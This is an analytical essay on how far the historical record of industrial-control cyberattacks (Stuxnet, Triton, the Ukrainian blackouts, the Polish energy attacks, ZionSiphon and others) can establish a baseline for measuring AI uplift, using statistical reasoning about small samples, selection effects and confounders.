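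The attackers struck all these sites on the same day, so they were probably ready at some before others. A coordinated campaign waits for the slowest site, or for a date chosen for other reasons, so the elapsed time at the quicker sites includes time spent waiting.

The required time would be the shortest period in which the same team could have carried out the attack with no reason to hide or wait. Nobody has measured it for any of these attacks. Elapsed time is counted from first access, and much of the work can be done before then, so it gives an upper limit only for an attacker who is equally well prepared. In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders spent almost a year in the network of a Saudi oil and gas plant before they reached the workstation for its safety controllers. Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, found that they installed their custom payload soon after, and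 concluded that they had built and tested it in advance. That would have required access to the same specialised equipment elsewhere. In Poland, the attackers damaged some of the farms' devices with a corrupted copy of the manufacturer's software. None of the farms used the version this copy was based on, so the attackers had probably obtained that version elsewhere.

An estimate of AI uplift based on elapsed time can therefore be wrong in two ways. The attackers may have written the payload before the measured period began, so the estimate would miss any work AI could save there. And if they wait three weeks for a missile strike after mapping a network, using AI to map it in an hour instead of a week does not make the attack happen any sooner.

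### The one estimate of a team's size

Symantec, which did much of the early analysis of Stuxnet, estimates in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) that a core team of five to ten people developed it over six months, or 30 to 60 person-months. At an invented cost of $15,000 per person-month, that comes to between $450,000 and $900,000. This is below the $1 million ceiling of RAND's OC3, the level of well-known criminal groups, though few people would place Stuxnet at that level.

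Symantec's figure is low partly because it excludes management, quality assurance, and the people who would have set up a copy of the target's equipment for testing. The attackers also used digital certificates stolen from two companies and exploited four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. In its full technical report, Symantec gives the headcount as part of an attack scenario that it describes as speculation based on Stuxnet's technical features.

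The estimate also covers only part of the project. When Symantec estimated one team and six months in 2010, it did not know about an older version of the program, which its researchers found later. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) traces that version back to control servers registered in November 2005. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware scanner two years later. The older version attacked different equipment in the plant and was partly based on a separate body of code, which was different enough to suggest different developers.

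In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the industrial security consultant Ralph Langner judges the older version of Stuxnet to be about ten times as complex as the newer one. The older version raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The newer one changed the speed of the rotors and was less carefully concealed. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into concealment. He argues that to make the sabotage look like unreliable machinery, the attackers had to build a working set of centrifuges and run it with real uranium gas.

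An attacker who did not care about being noticed could skip that expense. Langner therefore argues that an attack on infrastructure does not need a state's resources, even if Stuxnet had them. This is a good reason not to use Stuxnet's cost as the baseline for sabotage in general. But his "well over half" is a share of an unknown total, so we cannot use it to work out what the cheaper attack would cost.

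Specialists have also interpreted the same code differently. Symantec assumed that the attackers had deliberately disabled the pressure attack in the version it first analysed. The Langner Group (2011) found this implausible, and thought the few small errors in about 12,000 lines of code were normal for programmers under time pressure. Because experts can disagree about whether part of a program was meant to run, estimates of team size based on the code should have a very wide range.

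For the other attacks, dates are the best clues to effort. The security company ESET found that the attackers compiled Industroyer2 (turned its code into a working program) on 23 March 2022 and set it to run on 8 April. Those 16 days are a poor measure of the work, since programmers write a program before compiling it. Industroyer2 also reused code from the 2016 attack on Kyiv, so even the full time spent on it would only show how long a group takes to adapt a tool it already has. For the Ukrainian attack of October 2022, Mandiant's timeline suggests that the attackers had the final attack ready about two months after reaching the control system. That is probably the closest figure in the table to a development time, though it may also include idle weeks.

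PIPEDREAM, a toolkit that can attack controllers from several manufacturers, has no such timeline because nobody is known to have used it. Mandiant judged that a state very likely built it, partly because of the expertise and resources required. Inferring a state-sized budget from that attribution would therefore be circular.

### What the attackers had to know

Symantec's researchers had worked out what almost every part of Stuxnet did but could not tell which machines it controlled. The code set certain addresses to certain numbers, but each address could have controlled a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. When they announced their dossier, the researchers asked engineers with experience in several industries to contact them.

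The attackers had needed this knowledge in far more detail. The older version of Stuxnet looked for an arrangement of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, which matches the plant at Natanz. The newer one looked for particular makes of the devices that control motor speed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that even international nuclear inspectors did not know which makes the plant used. Langner thinks the attackers could not have learned enough from the plant's computers and network traffic alone, and that they drew on people who had previously sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme by supplying it with faulty equipment.

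Few attackers have sources like that. Cary and Cebul describe a second approach, in which attackers write a program that finds its own targets and guesses any details the attackers lack. Their example is the December 2016 attack on Kyiv. Two of the program's modules relied on information from the 2015 intrusion, and another two guessed the names of devices on the network. This was enough to open breakers and cut the power. The attackers also tried to make restoring the power dangerous by disabling the protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. This failed because they had made mistakes in the protocol the program used to communicate with the relays.

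The Triton attackers targeted a similar kind of protection, the safety controllers that shut a plant down when it approaches a dangerous state. An attacker who controls them can keep them from stopping an accident. Cary and Cebul note that about 18,000 other sites used the same device, but that the payload would not work elsewhere without changes. Even at the first site, an error in the code put the controllers into a fail-safe state, and they shut the plant down, which exposed the attack.

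The attackers behind the 2015 and 2022 blackouts did less engineering of their own. An operator's screen shows which breaker feeds which line and lets the user open the breaker, so an attacker who controls the screen can use much of the utility's knowledge of its own grid. The attack on the Polish farms took even less engineering. Many devices there still had their default passwords, and the attackers damaged the equipment that connects the farms to the grid operator without affecting generation. At the smaller heat and power plant, stopping the controllers was enough to shut down the turbine.

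So stopping a process may take only access and a working knowledge of the vendor's software. Process knowledge matters most to attackers who want to damage machinery or hide their actions. An AI model that can explain a plant to an outsider would mostly help these attackers. The table contains few attempts at either, and Stuxnet is the only one that seems to have worked.

### Effects that fail or stay brief

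Even for Stuxnet, the physical result is an inference. Albright and colleagues worked from the reports of international inspectors, who counted centrifuges at Natanz every few months. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them. Officials close to the inspectors said up to ten percent could fail in a normal year, or about 870 a year at the plant's peak of 8,692. Losing 1,000 within a few months is well above that rate, and the speeds in Stuxnet's code match this type of centrifuge. But a bad batch of parts could also have caused the failures, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same period. Langner calls the actual outcome unclear because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

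None of the other attacks is known to have destroyed production machinery, although several ruined control and communications equipment. The 2015 blackout lasted up to six hours. Cary and Cebul write that the 2016 blackout left Kyiv dark for "several hours", but most accounts say it lasted about an hour and affected only part of the city. A baseline that used the longer figure would overstate the damage several times over. Havex, which collected information on industrial networks, reportedly accidentally caused an emergency shutdown at a plant in 2014, which led to its discovery.

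In Poland, the attack on the larger plant failed because security software detected the wiper and blocked it. At the smaller plant, recovery began at about 7:30 in the morning while the intruders were still in the network, according to The Hacker News (2026), and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Maintenance was under way that day, and the staff assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, not that they were under attack. They could restart the plant without finding the cause because the attackers had stopped the machinery without breaking it.

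The 2015 and 2016 outages in Ukraine were brief because crews could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. In Poland, the choice of target limited the possible effect. CERT Polska calculates that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The attackers' own mistakes limited Triton and caused the last stage of the 2016 attack to fail. AI might help an attacker avoid coding errors, but it can't stop a crew from closing a breaker by hand. Even when a controller accepts a command, the command may not have a lasting physical effect. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap for AI agents.

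Sometimes the attackers may have wanted a limited effect. Langner argues that Stuxnet's attackers could have destroyed far more centrifuges but chose to wear them out slowly, because Iran kept thousands of spares and would have recovered from a single blow. He estimates that the slow approach set Iran back by about two years. Albright and colleagues point out that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number without being found. Whether an estimate should count Stuxnet as a success or a failure therefore depends on the attackers' goal, which they never published.

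### Which parts of the risk formula the cases can fill

The cases are more informative about damage per success than about the other three factors in the risk formula, at least when damage is measured in physical units. A blackout that affects 225,000 customers for at most six hours causes no more than 1.35 million customer-hours of lost power. The customer counts also allow a rough check on the SaferAI scenarios. The attack on a small utility cuts power to tens of thousands of customers, which is well within what has already happened, but the attack on a large one cuts power to a million, more than four times the largest number in the table. To convert these losses to dollars, an analyst needs separate data on what an hour without power costs.

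The probability of success is much harder to estimate. Seven of the eleven rows involve some physical disruption, if Stuxnet and Triton's unintended shutdown count. But the table leaves out attempts that nobody discovered or made public, so this 64 percent is not a success rate. For the same reason, the table can't be used to estimate the chance of getting through any single step. It only shows where some attacks went wrong, for example at the protective relays in Kyiv and the safety controllers in Saudi Arabia.

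The elapsed time of an operation doesn't determine how many a team can attempt in a year. If each operation takes nine months, a team can manage about 1.3 a year working on one target at a time, but dozens if it works on many targets in parallel, as the attackers in Poland did with more than 30 sites.

The number of actors depends on attribution, which is often disputed. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that CERT Polska had linked the December attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos had attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* names Sandworm, a Russian state group that Western governments blame for the earlier blackouts in Ukraine. The Polish attacks may add another actor able and willing to sabotage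 a power plant, unless Sandworm was responsible, in which case they add only attempts by a known actor.

The Polish campaign is also a doubtful source for a baseline without AI, because CERT Polska suspects that a language model wrote the core of one of the two wipers used. A wiper is among the simpler things an attacker needs, so any help was probably small, but the most recent case in the table may already include some AI uplift.

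## What a small and selected set of cases can support

The seven attacks in the table that physically disrupted something span about 15 years, from 2010 to 2025, so the simplest baseline is 7 ÷ 15, or a little under one attack every two years. That figure could be wrong because seven is a small number and because the table includes only attacks that somebody noticed, investigated and made public. Statistical methods can estimate the error from small numbers, but the error from selection depends on attacks that nobody has reported, so estimating it is mostly a matter of judgement.

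### The range of rates that fits seven attacks

Even if the underlying rate never changed, the count would vary by luck from one 15-year period to the next. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is λ attacks a year, the probability of exactly n attacks in T years is

> P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

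A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit seven attacks. At its lower limit, seven or more attacks would have only a 2.5 percent chance of happening, and at its upper limit, seven or fewer would have the same chance. A table in McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* puts these limits at 2.81 and 14.42 attacks over the 15 years. That is about 0.19 to 0.96 a year, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one attack every five years to nearly one a year.

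The same calculation for a narrower and a broader count gives very different answers:

| What the analyst counts | Attacks in 15 years | Average per year | 95 percent interval per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts in Ukraine | 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Any physical disruption in the table of cases | 7 | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.96 |
| Minor disruptions as well (invented count) | 20 | 1.33 | 0.81 to 2.06 |

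The broadest count would include events like one in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, when attackers got into a control screen and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to the blogger Hammer. The average under the broadest count is almost seven times as high as under the narrowest. That difference is larger than the fivefold range within the middle row, so the choice of what to count can affect the average more than chance does.

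Overlooking a single case can also skew the average. Hammer writes that the 2015 and 2016 attacks in Ukraine are the only confirmed cyberattacks to cut power, which leaves out the October 2022 attack that Mandiant investigated. Including it raises the average by half.

The choice of period introduces another error. Analysts tend to start counting with Stuxnet because it is the famous early case, but a period chosen to begin with an attack is certain to contain at least one. Excluding Stuxnet leaves six attacks in 15 years and lowers the interval to between 0.15 and 0.87 attacks a year.

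Average damage is even harder to estimate than the rate, because a few very large attacks can account for much of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that one successful attack in 50 does 100 times the usual damage. The long-run average is then about three times the usual damage, but a sample of seven successful attacks has an 87 percent chance of including none of the large ones. An analyst who averaged such a sample would estimate the expected damage at about a third of its true value.

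### How long a doubling would take to detect

Suppose attackers without AI disrupt a physical process once every two years on average, and AI doubles this to once a year. An observer who knows the old rate could use a one-sided 5 percent test, announcing an increase only if a count that high or higher would occur less than 5 percent of the time at the old rate. The table shows how likely the observer is to detect the doubling after a given number of years.

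| Years of observation | Attacks expected at the old rate | Attacks needed to announce an increase | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 percent |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 38 percent |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 54 percent |
| 20 | 10 | 16 | 84 percent |

Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which here takes about 20 years of data. AI models have been useful to attackers for a few years at most. If the number of physical attacks stayed flat over that time, that would be weak evidence that AI had not doubled the rate.

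Even this is optimistic, because nobody knows the old rate exactly. Suppose there were seven attacks in one 15-year period and fourteen in the next. If the rate had stayed the same, at least fourteen of the 21 attacks would still fall in the later period about 9 percent of the time. An observer who waited 15 years and saw the doubling they were looking for would therefore still fail the 5 percent test.

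### Campaigns by one group

The Poisson model assumes that one attack doesn't change the chance of another. The seven attacks fit this assumption badly. Four of them took place in Ukraine, where a long conflict gave attackers repeated reasons to strike, and more than one of those four is attributed to Sandworm. If the four count as one campaign, there are four independent events instead of seven. The interval for the rate of campaigns then runs from 0.07 to 0.68 a year, more than a ninefold range.

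Clustering also produces false alarms. Suppose attacks always came in pairs but still averaged one attack every two years. Over 20 years, the observer would expect five pairs. Eight or more pairs would reach the threshold of 16 attacks, and this would happen 13 percent of the time with no change in the underlying rate, although the test was supposed to raise a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time.

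The summer 2026 attacks on American water systems are an extreme example of clustering, with more than 30 systems hit in Minnesota within two days. If independent attacks happened once every two years, that many in two days would be practically impossible, so an analyst who counted each system separately would conclude that the rate had risen enormously. It is much more likely that one campaign hit many systems. Counting campaigns avoids this mistake but leaves even fewer events, and one government's decision to start or stop a campaign can then change the count more than any new AI model could.

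### Overspending and missing failures

Attackers may spend more on a successful operation than it requires. A state agency with a large budget and a strong wish to stay hidden will pay for extra testing, concealment and backup ways in. Stuxnet's makers did this if Langner is right that most of their development cost went into concealment. The well-known cases include several state operations, and security companies have more reason to publish long reports on ingenious malware than on attacks that used a default password. A baseline built on such cases will tend to overstate the minimum a capable attacker needs.

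Failures push the estimate the other way, because the effort behind a success includes the attempts that came to nothing:

> effort per success = effort on the successful attempt + (failures per success × effort on each failure)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a successful attack takes 30 person-months and that attackers fail four times for each success, spending 20 person-months on each failure. The total effort per success is then 110 person-months, but an analyst who sees only the successes would estimate 30. If AI halved the number of failures, attackers would save 40 person-months per success, and comparing only successful attacks would not reveal the saving.

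There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. They also concern different quantities. A group planning one operation wants to know the least effort it could take, while a forecaster of yearly harm needs to know the total effort that goes into all attempts.

### A sabotage tool that stayed hidden for two decades

Hidden attacks are hard to study, but occasionally one is discovered. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage tool whose main components date from 2005. According to *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026), the company's researchers found the tool while searching old malware collections for early programs built around a particular scripting language.

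The evidence had been available for years. Someone had uploaded part of the tool to VirusTotal, a public malware scanning service, nearly a decade earlier, but only one scanner flagged it, and with limited confidence. The name fast16 had been public since 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked material from the US National Security Agency, including a list meant to help the agency's operators avoid clashing with other states' tools on the same computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

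Fast16 altered the results of engineering simulations. SentinelOne first identified software for simulating crash tests, building structures and water flow among the possible targets. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) later narrowed the target to simulations of nuclear detonations. Parts of the tool acted only when the simulated material passed a density that uranium reaches when compressed in an implosion device. The tool made changes tailored to up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that its makers followed their target's software updates for years. Symantec could not establish how the people running the simulations reacted.

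Fast16 corrupted calculations rather than a running process, so it does not belong in the table as an eighth disruption. But it shows that even a sabotage tool that took a state's resources and unusual expertise to build can sit unrecognised in a public collection for years. SentinelOne thinks other important tools may still be sitting in such collections.

Late discoveries cause two problems for anyone looking for AI uplift. The last few years of any count will be incomplete, so an increase that has already begun can look like a quiet period. The share of attacks that become public can also change. If attackers carry out λ attacks a year and a share d of them become public, the observed rate is λ × d. The seven known disruptions could be all of them, or half of fourteen. If better monitoring doubled d while λ stayed the same, the published count would double, just as it would if AI doubled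 λ, so the count alone cannot distinguish the two. Poor logging lowers d. At the smaller Polish plant, the staff first blamed a contractor, and if everyone had accepted that explanation, the table would lack its fastest attack.

Even the dates of the attacks are disputed. SentinelOne places fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet. The Chinese security company Antiy objects in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that 2010 was only the year Stuxnet was exposed, and dates Stuxnet's first known attack to 2008. Symantec puts about two years between fast16 and Stuxnet's first activity. An analyst who dates attacks by first use may have to exclude Stuxnet from a period that starts in 2010, while one who dates them by discovery would place fast16 in 2026.

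Antiy also argues that the disclosure served American psychological warfare in the Middle East. Outsiders can hardly test that claim, and Antiy may have its own reasons for making it. But companies and governments choose what to publish and when, so the public cases are not a random sample of the attacks they know about.

### A water-plant attack that deleted itself

The malware ZionSiphon is a failure that became public. It first surfaced on 29 June 2025, days after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, and the security company Darktrace published an analysis in April 2026. The malware's developers designed it to raise chlorine levels and pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, and to delete itself on any computer outside its target list. Its check for the target country contains an error, so it deletes itself on computers in Israel too. Darktrace thought the developers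 had either disabled it on purpose, configured it wrongly or not finished it, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers detect ZionSiphon malware* (2026).

DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also raises the possibility that the program was partly meant to be found. The program contains a message about poisoning the people of Tel Aviv and Haifa, which would frighten readers whether or not the code worked. DomainTools considers an Iranian origin plausible but unproven, since someone else could have added the slogans to implicate Iran.

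Analysts disagree about how close ZionSiphon came to working. Darktrace thought it could have done real damage if activated, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls it a poor attempt to write industrial malware with a language model, and concludes that it would fail even without the error. The program and file names the malware looks for are fictional, and Dragos thinks a language model probably guessed them. DomainTools took many of the same names as evidence that the malware's developers had a structured understanding of a desalination plant. Dragos has the better argument, because a plausible file name is useless to an attacker if no plant has the file. DomainTools also found no code that could reliably control plant equipment.

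Dragos estimates that a working version would take months of research into water treatment and the specific plant, and probably an intrusion into the plant to collect the details. The mistake in the country check takes little work to correct, so it is a poor guide to how much work remained.

ZionSiphon is not in the table of cases because it disrupted nothing and wasn't part of a comparable campaign. Dragos regularly finds industrial attack tools in malware collections, and many of them don't work. It assessed ZionSiphon for its customers in March 2026 but published its view only after Darktrace's report, when it thought others were overstating the danger. Without that report, ZionSiphon's failure might have remained known only to Dragos's customers.

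Adding ten failures like this to the table would cut the apparent success rate, measured as the share of rows with a physical disruption, from 64 percent to 33 percent. But it's unclear which failures should count. An unfinished program that nobody tried to use is not an attempt, and ZionSiphon may have succeeded if its purpose was propaganda.

Kaspersky, another security company, counted roughly forty incidents at industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, as Help Net Security reports. Only a handful reached the machinery. If language models make it easy to write programs that look like industrial weapons, the number of apparent attempts could rise while the damage stays the same. Multiplying the higher number of attempts by the old success rate would then overestimate future harm. Press coverage can contain the same mistake. Sivesind (2026), in *ZionSiphon*, treated the program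 as a sign of an accelerating shift from digital disruption to physical destruction, although it could not run its own payload.

### What a few cases can still establish

A small sample can rule out extreme claims even when it cannot settle moderate ones. If physical disruptions happened once a century on average, the chance of seven or more in 15 years would be less than one in a billion, and counting any hidden ones would lower it further. Clustering makes this figure less exact, but even four independent campaigns would be very unlikely at that rate.

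Very large increases are also much easier to detect than a doubling. If AI raised the rate tenfold, from one attack every two years to five a year, the 5 percent test would have an 88 percent chance of detecting the increase within a year. A year with at most one attack would be strong evidence against a tenfold increase if attacks become public quickly. A power cut is hard to hide, but a utility may need months to find its cause.

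Hidden attacks can only add to the total, so the interval's lower limit of 0.19 attacks a year still holds for all attacks if the Poisson assumptions hold. The upper limit of 0.96 applies only to attacks that become public. The record is therefore stronger evidence that attacks are not extremely rare than that they are uncommon.

A single case can also refute a general claim. In one incident in Kaspersky's 2026 count, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. This refutes the claim that only an operation like Stuxnet can break machines, though nobody has published what the attack cost to carry out.

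Analysts can also combine the cases with other knowledge through Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, which expresses what they believed before looking at the cases, and update it with the evidence. A simple prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution, which works like imaginary data. If the prior is worth a attacks in b years, and the analyst then observes n attacks in T years, the new average estimate is

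> (a + n) ÷ (b + T)

Suppose one analyst's prior carries as much weight as observing one attack in two years, and another's as much as observing one in a hundred years. After seven attacks in 15 years, the first analyst's estimate is 8 ÷ 17, or 0.47 a year, and the second's is 8 ÷ 115, or 0.07. The estimates started fifty times apart and are still almost seven times apart. The second analyst has good reason to discard the prior rather than accept 0.07, because it implied less than a one-in-a-million chance of seven or more attacks in 15 years. A prior worth one attack in ten years gives an estimate of 0.32 a year and conflicts much less with the evidence.

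No such check is possible for the US grid because, according to Hammer, no cyberattack has ever blacked it out. Fifteen years without such an attack puts the upper 95 percent limit on the rate at 0.2 a year, or one blackout every five years. The analyst whose prior was equivalent to seeing one attack in two years now expects one every 17 years, and the sceptic expects one every 115. The sceptic's prior gave an 87 percent chance of no attacks in that period, and the other analyst's gave 12 percent. This favours the sceptic, but not by enough to rule the other analyst out. Their estimates for a US blackout still differ almost sevenfold, entirely because their priors differed.

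## What changed before AI: exposed equipment, shared tools and living-off-the-land methods

Even if analysts knew exactly how often attackers disrupted plants before AI, they could not attribute every later increase to AI. In late 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, began break-ins that compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers tampered with controllers at American water utilities in 2026, and that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identifies them as the same group. Báo Mới relays a count of more than 100 affected water facilities. AI models improved greatly between the two campaigns, but the United States also went to war with Iran, and the group spent 18 months preparing servers and engineering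 software.

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit AI with the effects of the war and the preparation as well. Statisticians call this problem confounding. If the changes act independently, their effects multiply:

> later rate ÷ earlier rate = effect of AI × effect of everything else that changed

Suppose publicly reported attacks rise sixfold over some period (the figures are invented). Over the same period, the number of reachable controllers grows by half, the number of hostile groups doubles, and better reporting raises the share of attacks that become public by a third. Together, those three changes multiply the count by 1.5 × 2 × 1.33, or about 4, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for AI rather than 6. Other changes can also hide AI's effect. If better defences halved the number of successful attacks while AI doubled it, the count would stay flat.

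In practice the changes don't act independently. A new group of political hackers may need both a controller that is on the internet and a script written by an AI model before it can attack, so there is no correct way to say how much of the attack is due to each.

### More equipment within reach

Thirty years ago, a plant's control screens and controllers were inside its fence, and anyone who wanted to change its chemical dosing had to enter the building. Hammer contrasts this with today's plants, where operators log in from home and vendors from other states, and a substation transformer streams measurements to the manufacturer's website. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson, who manages research on cyber sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, attributes the change to efficiency. Steffenson argues that the organisations most exposed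 to sabotage also have the strongest short-term incentives to stay connected.

Security companies measure exposure by scanning the internet for devices that respond. Skye Jacobs reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that in April 2026 the scanning company Censys found more than 5,200 reachable controllers made by Rockwell Automation, about three quarters of them in the United States. TechRadar reports that on 17 November the security firm Securin could still reach 791 units of one Rockwell model, the MicroLogix 1400. Attackers had locked water utilities out of that model during the summer. About seven in ten exposed units connected through mobile networks, often over modems that contractors had installed. Some contractors left no proper documentation, so some utilities may not know that their controllers are online.

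These two counts can't show a trend, because one covers all of Rockwell's controllers and the other only one model. Showing a trend would require repeating the same scan over many years. Exposure is almost certainly rising over the long term, but it can fall temporarily after a campaign frightens owners into disconnecting equipment. An analyst can therefore say that exposure made the 2026 attacks possible, but not how much of the increase since 2023 it explains.

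Attackers can find exposed equipment with almost no effort. Help Net Security reports that between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Only one machine tried to change anything. Because scanning already took so little effort, AI can save attackers little on this step.

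Some intruders have no interest in the machinery that a controller runs. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard found someone using supermarket refrigeration controllers to send spam and relay other people's internet traffic. To such an intruder, the controller is a small, unmonitored computer with a stable internet connection. An analyst who counts every compromised controller as an attempted cyber-physical attack will wrongly include these cases.

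### Equipment and knowledge that attackers can reuse

Many sites across several industries use the same controllers. According to the FBI, the Unitronics models hit in 2023 are common in water utilities and are also used by energy and food companies. Copeland's XWEB Pro is among the most widely deployed controllers for commercial refrigeration, according to Food & Drink Business. Attackers targeted Copeland's equipment, among other targets, on 11 October 2026, when they overrode the temperature controls at hundreds of French shops in one night.

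When many sites use the same equipment, each additional target takes little extra work. Suppose an attacker needs 240 hours to learn a controller and one hour to attack each site that uses it (both figures are invented). The first site takes 241 hours, but over 700 sites the average falls to about 1.3 hours per site. Someone who saw only the 700 attacks might think they were the work of an AI model, although the attacker could have achieved the same scale by learning one product well.

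Attackers can also build on published knowledge. Researchers share malware samples and explain how the malware works, and programmers publish free code libraries for industrial protocols, the languages in which controllers exchange data and commands. Help Net Security notes that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, so the barrier to that step was already low before language models arrived.

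Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks this public material made possible. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* lists easily available attack toolkits and technical documentation among the causes of the growing threat, but gives no figures. Ross Filipek of Corsica Technologies argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran‑Backed Threat Actors Hit US CNI Providers via Internet‑Facing OT* that every campaign, even one that only partly succeeds, makes the next one easier. That is plausible, since a successful attack shows other groups what can be done. But ZionSiphon's developers had access to the same public material and still produced malware that could not work.

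Published software flaws are a clearer case. The attackers in the French case used a known flaw, according to ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks*, and the company behind many of the units said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software. When researchers publish a flaw, owners who install the update become safer, but the rest become easier to attack. Which effect is larger depends on how many owners update, and small shops and waterworks rarely have anyone responsible for doing so.

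The effects of AI and public knowledge are also hard to separate. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that larger attack groups already build their own language models for cyberattacks and use them to plan attacks based on previous ones against industrial systems. If so, the published reports on Stuxnet and its successors are a change that came before AI, but they also help make the AI useful.

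### More attackers with a reason to act

Political hacking revived around the world from early 2022, according to a Mandiant analysis that WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience* (2024) summarises for water utilities. ChatGPT was not released until that November, so AI can't have started this increase, though it may have contributed to it later.

The timing of the war with Iran creates a harder problem. The United States and Israel began strikes in late February 2026. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US bodies, the group had been disrupting controllers in the United States since at least March, probably in response to the hostilities. Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used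 software. A monthly chart of attacks would show a jump in spring 2026 whether the cause was the war, better AI or both.

Attackers are also easy to overcount because one group can use several names. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that French officials describe CyberAv3ngers and Cyber Isnaad Front as two fronts for a single Iranian unit called Shahid Kaveh. The US Department of Defense's advisory on the Unitronics attacks, *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), describes Soldiers of Solomon as another group with reported links to CyberAv3ngers, while the 2026 FBI advisory lists it as another name for CyberAv3ngers. Someone who counted each name as a separate group would overstate the number of attackers and might use AI or another cause to explain an increase that never happened.

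Groups like these also have reason to exaggerate. Before the Unitronics campaign, CyberAv3ngers falsely claimed to have compromised several critical infrastructure organisations in Israel, so counts based on attackers' claims can be wrong too.

### Better monitoring and uneven regulation

Like better monitoring, stricter disclosure rules raise the number of known attacks. American listed companies now have to report serious cyberattacks to the securities regulator, as the packaging manufacturer West Pharmaceutical Services did in May 2026. Counting rules matter as much. Kaspersky's count of roughly forty industrial incidents in the second quarter of 2026 came mainly from researchers' publications. For the same quarter, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) counted 163 that the victims had confirmed. An analyst who compared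 an earlier figure from one series with a later figure from the other would find a fourfold change caused entirely by the counting rules.

Even when people notice damage, it can remain unclear whether a cyberattack caused it. In summer 2026, food spoiled at shops on US military bases when refrigerators warmed up overnight. US officials suspect Iran, but the Pentagon has not publicly concluded that a cyberattack was the cause, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

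Better defences should reduce the number of successful attacks. Discussing a 2026 Dragos report, SANS notes that the same intrusions were slower, noisier and easier to manage in well-designed networks. Kaspersky's *Q2 2026 saw a rise in ransomware targeting Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that the share of industrial computers on which its software blocked malicious files fell to its lowest level since 2022, even though the share facing ransomware rose in almost every region. The overall fall is encouraging, but it could also occur if attackers switched from malware to legitimate tools.

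Weak defences that have lasted for years can explain an increase in attacks only in combination with something that did change, such as attackers' motives or methods. In 2023, a federal appeals court blocked the Environmental Protection Agency's planned cybersecurity audits of water utilities, and Kaspersky ICS CERT calls the 2026 incidents at water utilities the logical result. But utilities did not have to undergo these audits before 2023 either, so the ruling can explain only why their defences stayed weak. Poor passwords cannot explain the increase by themselves either. Hammer recounts that the agency reported in May 2024 that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic security requirements.

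### From custom malware to the vendor's own software

Living off the land means attacking with legitimate tools and functions already in the target environment, or with the vendor's software, instead of custom malware. In an office network, an intruder might use the administrators' remote-access program. In a plant, they might use the operators' screens or the engineers' software for programming the controllers.

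Attackers have used both custom malware and legitimate software for a decade. In Ukraine, they caused the blackouts of 2015 and October 2022 mostly through the operators' own software, but used purpose-built malware in the attacks of 2016 and 2024. More recently, attackers have been using legitimate software against exposed controllers in large campaigns.

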